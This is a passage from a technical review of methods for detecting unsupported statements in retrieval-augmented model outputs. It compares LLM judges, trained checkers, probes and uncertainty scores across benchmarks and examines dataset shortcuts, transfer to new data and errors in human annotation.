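Parchiev and colleagues call the last of these a judge, but it learned from RAGTruth's labels, which makes it a trained checker regardless of its architecture. Training raised the same small model's score by 0.14 to 0.28, moving it from the lower half of the table to the top. GPT-5.4-mini, with no preparation, did about as well as probes trained on the labels.

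The encoders performed surprisingly poorly. DeBERTa ranked business descriptions no better than chance, yet its F1 on them was 0.783, roughly what a rule that flags everything would get. ModernBERT's F1 on summaries was 0.275, whereas LettuceDetect, with the same encoder and training corpus, had reached 0.597. LettuceDetect was trained on labels for individual words, which give a model far more information than a single label for a long summary. The low scores probably result from how Parchiev and colleagues trained these encoders rather than from a limit of encoders in general.

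They left the generator's uncertainty out of this test. The original models' probabilities are not available, and they consider the uncertainty of a substitute too poorly matched to the original's. To test uncertainty fairly, they had Qwen3-4B write its own answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set in which some passages do not contain the answer:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
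| RAUQ | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.636 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.674 |
| Best uncertainty scores combined | 0.690 |
| DeBERTa encoder, fine-tuned | 0.777 |
| Best probe | 0.784 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.870 |

Even with the right model's probabilities, uncertainty performed much worse than the trained detectors, though it beat Qwen3-4B's prompted verdicts on that model's own answers. When Parchiev and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B only whether a passage could answer the question, its AUROC was 0.924, so it can evidently understand the passages. It may have trouble finding fault with text it has just written.

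### Marking spans

The differences shrink when detectors have to mark the unsupported words. Parchiev and colleagues tested this on PsiloQA, a dataset whose errors come from generators having to answer without the passage they needed. The best probe reached a character-level AUROC of 0.760, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reached 0.758. Qwen3-4B was better at finding the boundaries. The overlap between its marked text and the annotated text was 69% of their combined extent, compared with 64% for ModernBERT and 61% for the best probe.

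F1 hardly separated the detectors. All scored between 0.72 and 0.75 except the prompted Qwen3-4B, which had an F1 of 0 and an average precision of 0.513. Its ranking was at chance, where average precision roughly equals the share of unsupported characters, so about half the characters in this set must be unsupported. Marking every character would therefore score an F1 of about 0.68, which makes it hard for a good detector to stand out on F1.

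Comparing AUROCs also favours the probes somewhat, because they give each stretch of text a graded score. The language models only tag text as unsupported, which provides a single operating point.

### Signals from four generators

A single generator is a narrow basis for judging uncertainty methods. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on responses by four generators, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3, and every detector that needed probabilities or hidden states took them from the model that had written the response. Two of the benchmark's 17 datasets concern text written from a longer source: RAGTruth's inputs, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles to summarise in one sentence. The first four columns are AUROCs on RAGTruth's inputs, and the last is the range on XSum:

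| Detector | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3 (14B) | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the generator states | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Generator's verdict on its own response | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59–0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
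| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57–0.67 |
| MIND | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |
| PRISM | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.62–0.68 |

SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are probes on hidden states, and one of them led on RAGTruth's inputs for every generator. But all three were trained on the benchmark's labels, using 60% of each dataset, while the other five methods had no training. MIND was designed to work without human labels, and the benchmark's overview lists it as unsupervised, but Li and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to train the version they ran.

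A fourth probe, ICR Probe, used both labels and hidden states but scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on RAGTruth's inputs, so these were not enough by themselves. The best method also changed with the generator. PRISM ranked first on Llama 3.1 but behind perplexity on both Qwen3 models, so a probe picked by its score on one model could easily be a poor choice for another.

Perplexity did reasonably well here for a score that takes almost no compute. Semantic entropy requires several extra responses and did worse than perplexity for all four generators, probably because it works less well on longer outputs.

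GPT-4o-mini labeled a response correct if it agreed with a reference answer, which makes the XSum results in particular less reliable. The XSum reference is the journalist's opening sentence, and Maynez and colleagues found that 77% of such sentences contained content missing from the article. A faithful summary may therefore be labeled incorrect because it picks a different fact from the journalist's, and an unsupported detail may be labeled correct because it matches the journalist's. All the XSum scores lie between about 0.50 and 0.70, and label errors may partly explain why they are low.

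### Scientific claims

Experts supplied the labels in a 2025 competition on scientific question answering, which the publisher Elsevier prepared (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*). A research assistant answered 488 questions from abstracts, and its answers yielded 4,592 claims. A language model then inserted errors into 65% of the claims. Competitors had to label each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable.

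Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, tried three approaches. They fine-tuned encoders that had already learned NLI. They also trained a classifier on the cosine similarity between claim and abstract together with an NLI model's probabilities, and they prompted Qwen3-8B with a few examples. The measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the three labels in proportion to their frequency:

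| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Similarity and NLI probabilities, general embeddings | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.45 |
| Similarity and NLI probabilities, embeddings fine-tuned on the task | 0.51 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.58 |

The fine-tuned encoder clearly won, but the design put prompting at a disadvantage. The organisers chose validation and test claims on which their own language-model detector had disagreed with the first expert, and further experts then settled the label. This mostly excluded claims that a language model could easily classify. The organisers also split the data by claim rather than by question, so a fine-tuned model had already trained on other claims from the same answers.

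Selection cannot be the whole explanation, though. Galimzianova and colleagues also held out 10% of the training data, including claims on which the detector and the expert had agreed. DeBERTa correctly labelled 76% of the claims in this held-out set, while Qwen3-8B correctly labelled about 57% in a similar set.

The choice of model matters more. Another team, whose best model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, used only prompting and scored 0.58 on the final test, against 0.59 for Galimzianova and colleagues. With 500 test claims, that difference could easily be due to chance. The winning entry combined two fine-tuned encoders and scored 0.62. The result therefore favours training over prompting a small model, but provides little evidence on whether training beats prompting a strong one.

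### Why the orders differ

The comparisons disagree most clearly on whether judges or trained checkers perform better. The judge won in Bouke's comparison, and trained models won in the other two. Training data explains most of this difference. MiniCheck and AlignScore had not been trained on RAGTruth's annotations, whereas the winners in the other two comparisons had been trained on the same corpus that supplied the test cases and had learned its rules for what counts as an error.

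Chen and colleagues provide a more direct check, because they ran the same methods on four sets of questions with sources. HaluEval's errors are planted. RAGTruth, a small set called Dolly and their own TRIVIA+ contain errors that arose in ordinary output, with labels from people. The scores are F1, and the first row gives roughly what flagging every answer would achieve:

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
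|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT with samples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each set | 0.996 | 0.671 | not run | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on planted errors, moderately ahead of the judge on RAGTruth and slightly behind it on TRIVIA+. The comparison somewhat favoured the fine-tuned model, because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1, while the judge only answered yes or no. On natural errors, a strong judge and a checker trained on the same corpus perform similarly, and which one does better depends on the dataset.

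The source of the test labels can favor one method over another. When Chen and colleagues replaced TRIVIA+'s human test labels with a language model's, the F1 of the judge with a few examples in its prompt rose from 0.692 to 0.929, while the fine-tuned model's rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. A judge gets credit for mistakes it shares with the labels, so outscoring other methods on model-generated labels is weak evidence that it detects unsupported text better.

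Results also disagree because some studies measure uncertainty with a model other than the one that generated the text. Belikova and Rykov point out that taking probabilities or hidden states from a different model changes the signal itself. Bouke computed perplexity with models that had not written the text, which could have made uncertainty look worse than it is. But this does not fully explain uncertainty's low rank, because Parchiev and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the generator's own probabilities, and no untrained uncertainty score on SQuAD 2.0 or on RAGTruth's inputs exceeded 0.75.

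The ranking also depends on whether a tool judges whole responses, sentences or spans. Encoders that looked weak when giving one verdict per response were competitive at marking spans, and Bouke's gap improved when it scored sentences separately. Response-level scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a tool to mark sentences.

Across these comparisons, models that process the whole source together with the output consistently rank first, provided they are either capable general models or have been trained on examples of the same kind of text. Probes trained on labels and checkers that see the source in chunks come next. The likelihood gap at best matches these chunked checkers. Perplexity, entropy and agreement between samples usually come last, although SelfCheckGPT roughly matched the judge on Dolly and TRIVIA+ when a strong model supplied the samples. The rank of small general models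 without task-specific training varies, and Qwen3-4B's verdicts fell below plain entropy on SQuAD 2.0.

Similarity to the source is harder to rank because these comparisons include it only as one input to a classifier. The closest evidence is Ansari and Agrahari's test on RAGTruth answers, where embedding distance did worse than perplexity, which would rank similarity last.

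## Do detectors still work on new errors, generators and domains?

The detectors that score best on RAGTruth have usually been trained on it. They may have learned to judge whether a source supports a statement, or they may have learned which kinds of text in RAGTruth tend to contain errors. Either would produce a high score on RAGTruth's own test set, but only the first would help with a new generator or a new kind of document. Belikova and Rykov expect that more training on labelled examples will often raise accuracy on similar data but make a detector harder to use on other kinds of data.

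### Length, generator and shared sources

Answer length is the simplest clue. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat elaborate detectors. In HaluEval, an extreme case, picking the shorter of the two answers is right about 96% of the time. Sometimes this pattern comes from how people build a dataset, but answers with more claims also have more chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being unsupported, a response with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing an error. But length can't show which of the ten claims is wrong, and it doesn't help when all answers are about equally long. Ansari and Agrahari matched their answers by word count for this reason.

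Knowing which model wrote a response can also help predict its label. In RAGTruth's question answering, Llama-2-7B makes errors about twelve times as often as GPT-4. A detector that ignored the source and scored each response by its model's error rate would have an AUROC of 0.72, based on the counts that Shen reports for the six models. Perplexity reached only 0.58 on the same kind of responses. Since models differ in style, a classifier could learn to recognise them from the text alone.

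The third shortcut arises when the same source appears in both training and test data. RAGTruth has six responses to almost every source, so if a random 80% of the responses go to training, nearly every test response will share its source with at least one training response. One restaurant record in the corpus lists no WiFi, but Llama-2-7B's description of the restaurant offers free WiFi. A detector trained on another model's description with the same mistake could have memorized it and flag this one without comparing it with the record. Researchers usually prevent this by keeping all responses to one source on the same side of the split.

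### A rule that only recognises the task

Dubanowska and colleagues looked for shortcuts in SAPLMA, ReDeEP and SEP, three published detectors that use a model's internal signals. ReDeEP scores a response by how much the model attends to the source and how much its later processing adds from memory. SEP is a probe that estimates semantic entropy from hidden states.

They also trained their own simple classifiers on the hidden states, and one on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them inactive.

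They then wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama-2-7B's responses, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA, 0.714 for SEP and 0.733 to 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP, all published methods. The rule works because 86% of that model's business descriptions contain errors, compared with about half of its other responses. The task is also easy to recognise because the business records are in JSON, a data format. A linear probe on the hidden states identified the task with no ranking errors.

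Results within each task show how much was left:

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA, rerun | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
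| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

ReDeEP and SAPLMA scored higher on the pooled data than on any single task, as one would expect if they were partly recognising the task. Some information about errors remained, but plain logistic regression extracted it at least as well as the published methods.

Dubanowska and colleagues next tested detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth on SQuAD, where models also answer questions from a passage. The AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Classifiers trained on SQuAD had reached 0.66 to 0.69, so the hidden states contained usable information that the RAGTruth detectors didn't pick up. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was no better.

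The collapse may look worse than it was for some of these detectors. The simple classifiers' AUROCs nearly always equal their average recall, which suggests that the researchers computed them from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. If a classifier flags everything in a new dataset, its verdicts give an AUROC of 0.5, even if its scores still rank the responses well. The sparse autoencoder classifier did this on several new tasks, flagging every response. But SAPLMA and ReDeEP, whose AUROCs appear to come from graded scores, did little better than chance on SQuAD, at 0.55 and 0.52.

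The study covers only detectors that use internal signals. It doesn't show that a checker like MiniCheck, which compares two texts, would fail in the same way.

### One signal, six generators

A detector can also depend on which model wrote the text. Shen tested this with a graph for each answer to a RAGTruth question. A program embeds the question, the retrieved passages and every longer sentence of the answer. It links two passages, or a passage and the question or an answer sentence, if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4. From the graph it computes

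score = (coverage + density + connectivity − isolation) / 3

Coverage is the share of answer sentences that link to at least one passage, and isolation is the share with no link. Density is the average share of passages that a sentence links to, and connectivity is the share of sentences with a path to the question. A high score should mean that the passages support the answer.

On average, supported answers scored slightly higher than unsupported ones for the three Llama 2 models, but lower for Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard included a step that isn't in the passages, yet it received a perfect score because its wording was so close to theirs. Shen concludes that weaker models drift from the source when they make things up, while stronger models stay close to it.

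This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. If the overall error rates apply to the test set, it contains only about six faulty answers by GPT-4 and 11 by GPT-3.5. The reversal also depends on the threshold for a link. When Shen raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.7, supported answers scored higher for all six models.

Shen also reversed the sign of the score for the GPT and Mistral models, which raised the pooled AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669. But the AUROC was only 0.524 within the Llama group and 0.509 within the GPT and Mistral group. The pooled figure is so far above both that the difference must come from pairs of responses from different groups. Reversing the sign shifted one group's scores relative to the other's, and the Llama models make more errors, so the improvement probably comes from recognising which group of models generated a response.

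### Training on five sources and testing on a sixth

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, studied cheap detectors that could decide which answers need a closer check. The simplest measures the share of an answer's content words that are missing from the source. A trained version feeds this share into a logistic regression together with other measures, such as answer length, matching numbers and the longest copied run of words. They kept all six responses to a RAGTruth source together when they split the data. The AUROCs were:

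| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words, untrained | 0.702 | 0.676 | 0.687 | 0.779 |
| ROUGE-L, untrained | 0.739 | 0.694 | 0.713 | 0.792 |
| Trained combination | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.663 | 0.798 |

Training helped on questions and hurt on business descriptions. Every pooled score is again higher than the same detector's score on any single task.

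These results also make similarity to the source look more useful. On RAGTruth's questions, word overlap scores 0.70 to 0.74, whereas embedding distance scored only 0.519 in Ansari and Agrahari's test. On the pooled responses, word overlap also beat two seemingly stronger checkers, HHEM (0.655) and an NLI model (0.560). Both were at a disadvantage, because HHEM received only the first 512 tokens and the NLI model received only the three source sentences that shared the most words with the answer.

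For a harder test, Liu and colleagues used HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 answers from six datasets. When training and test answers came from the same six datasets, a trained combination of word measures had an AUROC of 0.879. They then left out one dataset at a time and trained on the other five:

| Dataset left out | Missing words, untrained | Combination trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
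| HaluEval | 0.894 | 0.492 |
| covidQA | 0.731 | 0.594 |
| RAGTruth | 0.702 | 0.218 |
| PubMedQA | 0.540 | 0.487 |
| DROP | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| FinanceBench | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| Mean | 0.644 | 0.466 |

On RAGTruth, the trained detector ranked most pairs in the wrong order, although one of its inputs alone ranked 70% correctly. Liu and colleagues think the detector had learned how answer format and word overlap relate to errors in particular datasets. Keeping responses to the same source together doesn't prevent this, because a dataset has the same format across all its sources.

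The untrained score was also useless on DROP and FinanceBench. A wrong answer in DROP may well be another number from the same passage, in which case no word in the answer is missing from the source.

### Planted and natural errors

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by how their errors were produced. Natural errors arise when a model does its ordinary task. Semi-natural errors also come from a model, but under conditions that make mistakes likely, such as withholding the passage it needs. Synthetic, or planted, errors are made deliberately, by changing a correct text or telling a model to write a false one. Planting errors takes little effort and lets researchers control their type and number, but it can leave traces that a detector learns to spot.

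A detector can do much worse on a model's own answers than on planted errors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a probe that tracks how hidden states change between layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's planted errors, where a score based only on the text of the answers reached 0.98. When a model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62.

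They also tested over 20 methods on RAGTruth and say that none scored above 0.57, but in their own results, a probe on how much hidden states vary between repeated answers scored 0.78. The near-chance results for the rest are weak evidence that probes can't detect natural errors, because the test used only 100 responses and the probes had only 400 to train on. With more training data, Parchiev and colleagues' best probes reached 0.83 to 0.88 on the same corpus.

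Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe scored 0.915 on HaluBench, which they take as a sign of real detection. But HaluBench contains HaluEval's planted answers, and word measures alone scored 0.879 on it in *RAGScope*, so the probe may have found the same differences in format.

Planted errors can also change which detector looks best. Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMix*, compared seven detectors on 6,500 examples from existing datasets for inference, question answering and summarisation. To make an unfaithful summary, they paired a human-written summary with an unrelated document. Their own company's LLM judge came first with an accuracy of 0.82, just ahead of MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version and Lynx, an 8-billion-parameter detector, both at 0.81. Results on individual datasets varied far more:

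| Detector | RTE (inference) | PubMedQA | CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | Government report summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery and colleagues' judge | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Lynx | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| HHEM | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Emery and colleagues suspect that some detectors were trained on some of these datasets. Lynx is a likely case, since its developers released it with HaluBench, which includes PubMedQA.

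They attribute the results on summaries to length. The judge and MiniCheck check one sentence at a time and flag a summary if any sentence fails, so they flagged many long summaries that were labelled faithful. This is a real weakness, but the way the errors were made exaggerates it. A summary of an unrelated document is wrong throughout, so a lenient detector that scores the whole text can catch it easily. HHEM, which works this way, had an accuracy of 0.92 on government reports. On FaithBench, where models made the errors and the annotators chose difficult cases, its balanced accuracy on whole summaries was only 0.53. Sinha's contrast between swapped answers and HaluEval also shows that detection results depend heavily on the kind of planted error.

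HalluMix has its own shortcut. To imitate poor retrieval, Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant pieces of text to the sources of faithful examples only. A detector trained on this dataset could learn that a long, disjointed source means a faithful answer.

None of these transfer tests uses responses from the strongest models of late 2026. If Shen is right that better models make mistakes that are closer to the source, detectors that performed well on Llama 2 may miss more of the errors that people encounter now.

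### More varied training data

People who train detectors argue that these failures come from narrow training data. Si and colleagues say that NLI models perform poorly on varied kinds of error, and that developers have therefore turned to synthetic examples. The strongest evidence for this argument is MiniCheck, which was not trained on RAGTruth. In Bouke's comparison, only the LLM judge ranked that corpus's sentences better.

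How well a detector transfers depends on what changes. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) proposed separate tests for errors written by a different model, errors of a different type, and a different task. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific peer reviews, reports results for the first kind of test, with detectors trained on errors that one model inserted and tested on errors from two others. F1 for detecting errors changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But all three models followed the same list of error types, so little changed in the test besides the model that inserted the errors.

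*HalluPeer* also tested a detector trained only on planted errors on natural ones. Annotators found 20 natural errors in 1,161 reviews from another conference, and the detector caught all 20. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only about one flag in 14 was correct. This is good evidence that training on planted errors can help find natural ones, though 20 cases are too few to show how often the detector would miss one.

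*Hallucination Self-Play* keeps changing the planted errors, because errors from a fixed generator soon become too predictable for the detector to learn from.

If a detector fails on a new domain, retraining it on a few labelled examples from that domain can help. Liu and colleagues trained their word-based detector separately on each HaluBench dataset. With 25 labelled answers, its mean AUROC was 0.639, about the same as the 0.644 of the untrained score. It rose to 0.665 with 50 labels and 0.685 with 200. Many organisations could label 200 answers, but the gain of about 0.04 over the untrained score is modest. A stronger checker might improve more with the same labels.

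### Scores that need no training

The other option is to use a score that needs no training, so it can't have memorised a benchmark. *RAGScope*'results support this: on datasets left out of training, the untrained share of words missing from the source beat the trained combination by 0.18 on average.

Many untrained methods still have settings that their developers choose on a benchmark. ReDeEP trains no classifier, but it has settings for which attention heads and layers to use and how to weight them. Its AUROC on Dolly, a small set of questions with sources, was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. Shen's threshold of 0.4 is another setting that changed the result.

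Perplexity has almost nothing to tune, but its performance varies widely across domains. In the tests by Li and colleagues, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.74 on RAGTruth's inputs, 0.54 on news summaries and 0.80 on requests to use software tools. So although an untrained score can be built without labels, its users still need labeled examples from a new domain to find out whether it works there.

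## Do people agree on what is unsupported?

Every score in the preceding sections measures agreement with labels. Most of the labels come from people, who overlook errors, mark supported sentences as unsupported and sometimes disagree about what a source supports. A detector loses points when it judges a mislabelled sentence correctly, and where careful readers disagree, there may be no right verdict.

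The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Peisakhovsky and colleagues had 150 examples annotated twice for FINAL, and the annotators agreed on 88% of them. They would have agreed on about 56% by chance, so κ is (0.88 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.73. FINAL leaves out 181 examples in which the annotators couldn't tell whether a suspected error was real, so it contains fewer doubtful cases than ordinary text.

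Agreement is higher when a task leaves less to interpret. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting false answers, two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified ones, and κ was at least 0.94 for every model. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared edited texts with the originals to find planted errors, and κ averaged 0.83. The annotators of TRIVIA+ had to read long sources to find natural errors, and Chen and colleagues report a κ of only 0.46, using a version of the measure for more than two annotators.

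### A second look at RAGTruth

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published new labels for 2,675 responses, nearly all of RAGTruth's test set. They used a language model to judge every response, and its judgments differed from the original annotators' on 1,546. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and discussed their differences, which left fewer than 0.5% in dispute. For the other responses, the researchers kept the original labels after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correct.

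In 676 of the 1,546 responses, the original annotators had marked no error at all. The review added 3,540 spans:

| Type of error | Added spans | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 (39%) | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is a common route to Syria |
| Wrong number or logic | 900 (25%) | 100 people fell ill | 100 passengers fell ill |
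| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | a fraternity would have to show damages to sue | it cannot show financial harm |
| Interference from memory | 286 (8%) | the plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | the plaintiff is "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 (10%) | | |

The contradicted ferry sentence is modelled on the second row. The full response gives "100 passengers and 5 crew", which makes 105 people instead of 100. Both figures occur in the source, so someone who checks only whether the numbers match will miss the error.

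That is plainly a mistake, but some of the other additions are debatable. If Turkey is the easiest way into Syria, many readers would infer that it is a common route. Generalisations and inferences make up 56% of the added spans, and for both the annotator has to decide how far a response may go beyond the source's wording. The new labels are therefore stricter as well as more complete.

The procedure also favoured change, because the reviewers only saw responses that a model had already flagged. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of responses they reviewed and the number whose labels changed, which would mean that they changed the labels of every response they reviewed. They also developed the detector that ranked first on the new labels. But an earlier re-annotation, RAGTruth++, supports the same conclusion. Two annotators working independently raised the number of marked spans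 in 408 responses from 86 to 865, so the original annotators clearly missed a lot.

### How a correct detector loses points

Suppose 50 of 100 responses contain an unsupported statement, but the annotators noticed only 30 of them. Detector A flags exactly those 50. Detector B learned from the annotators' labels and tends to miss what they missed. It flags 27 of the 30 responses they marked and 3 of the 20 they overlooked.

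| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, annotators' labels | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Detector B, annotators' labels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detector A, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detector B, correct labels | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The faulty labels rank the worse detector first. They also give Detector A a false positive rate of 20/70, or 29%, although it made no errors.

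The proportions are realistic, since Yu and colleagues count 1.68 times as many faulty responses as the original annotators did. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original annotations, behaves much like Detector B. Its large version had an F1 of 0.79 on the original test labels, but Yu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.68 on the new labels. By the new labels, 91% of the responses it flagged were faulty (a precision of 0.91), but it missed 45% of the faulty responses (a recall of 0.55).

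Errors missing from the original labels may also explain why gpt-6-sol raised so many false alarms in the comparison of decision models. That test also used 2,675 RAGTruth responses, apparently the same ones. Gpt-6-sol flagged about 500 of the 1,732 responses that had no marked error, and the new labels mark errors in 676 such responses. If most of the responses it flagged are among those 676, its true accuracy is far higher than its score.

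F1 scores on the new labels also need careful interpretation. About 59% of the responses now count as faulty, up from 35%, so a rule that flags every response would score about 0.74. Yu and colleagues' own detector scored highest, at 0.85, but Vectara's, which came second, scored 0.72, slightly below that rule.

### Corrections in the other direction

Annotators also mark errors that aren't there. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked each claim. The researchers then reviewed 344 claims where at least one model had disagreed with the label and other models had found its reasons sound. They judged 117 claims mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, together about 16% of the 1,749. In the first round, the two people reviewing each claim agreed 52% of the time.

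Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". Labels for the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN changed the most. Of the 47 claims labelled unsupported there, at least 26 lost that label, either because the source supported them or because the case was ambiguous. The top scores on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard are very close and AggreFact-CNN has few unsupported claims, so label errors in that dataset could easily decide the order of the top scores.

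The corrections also changed the ranking of nine models. The macro-F1 of MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but it fell from second place to fifth because the general models gained more. On the ambiguous claims alone, judged by their original labels, MiniCheck came first with 30.9, while OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4.

Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. Their selection method is probably another reason. A claim came up for review only if at least one of four large language models had rejected its label, and other large models are likely to reject the same labels. If all four made the same mistake as the annotator, the mistake stayed in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues left these models out of the ranking, but the method still favours models that reason like those four.

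The problem is worse in Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026). *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* used 235 labelled news summaries, but two people reviewed only the 41 on which the original label, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did not all agree. Across the whole set, Gemini agreed with 88% of the labels before the review and 96% afterwards, and GPT-5 Mini rose from 86% to 90%. But the reviewers read both models' explanations before deciding, and when they couldn't agree, they took a majority vote that included the two models. The models therefore influenced the labels used to score them. Some of the gain is probably real, but we can't tell how much from this design.

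### Sentences that need outside knowledge

More careful annotation cannot resolve every disagreement. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. A summary of the article says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Annotators who know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket will consider this claim supported, while others will consider it unsupported because the article doesn't mention the tournament.

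For such cases they added a label, "Out-Dependent". With D for the document, E for outside knowledge and s for the sentence, it applies when

D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s

Knowledge of the language itself doesn't count as outside knowledge. Another label, "Ambiguous", covers sentences that would get different labels depending on how they are read. One summary describes a factory that "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

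Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries and checked each other's work. They also reviewed every label that conflicted with the output of any of five language models, except those already marked as doubtful. Even so, Ding and colleagues thank a reader for correcting dozens of errors.

In the first version of the benchmark, from October 2025, about 8% of the sentences were Out-Dependent. In the revised version, about 9% were Out-Dependent, 15% were unfaithful and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. At GPT-5's rate, a summary of average length, five sentences, has about a 27% chance of containing at least one unfaithful sentence, if errors are independent. The documents come from FaithBench, which selected hard cases, so the rates for ordinary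 articles may be lower.

Ding and colleagues also tested detectors on the sentences that were clearly faithful or unfaithful. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5, compared with 60.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. GPT-5 was one of the five models whose disagreement with the labels had prompted a review of them. This gives it some advantage, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 22 points. When the general models had to choose among all the labels, they mostly classified Out-Dependent sentences as supported, which is the same leniency that judges show towards true additions.

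### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues designed TRIVIA+ after listing seven properties that a good benchmark should have, among them natural errors, labels checked by people, and long sources. Its sources average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000, while those for RAGTruth's questions average 1,300 and never exceed 2,800. Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels:

- **Supported:** the source agrees with it.
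- **Contradicted:** the source conflicts with it.
- **Not Mentioned:** the source neither confirms nor refutes it.
- **Supplementary:** it doesn't bear on the question, as with "The answer is based on my understanding of the article".

An answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence is Contradicted or Not Mentioned, which was the case for 1,123 of the 3,224 answers.

The 18 annotators had two rounds of training. Afterwards, each was right about 77% of the time on average, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and they had only two labels, agreeing pairs would be right 92% of the time. With four labels that figure should be higher, because two people who are both wrong could choose different labels. The annotators therefore tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding votes can help. Chen and colleagues collected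 up to six votes per sentence and dropped several weak annotators after the first round.

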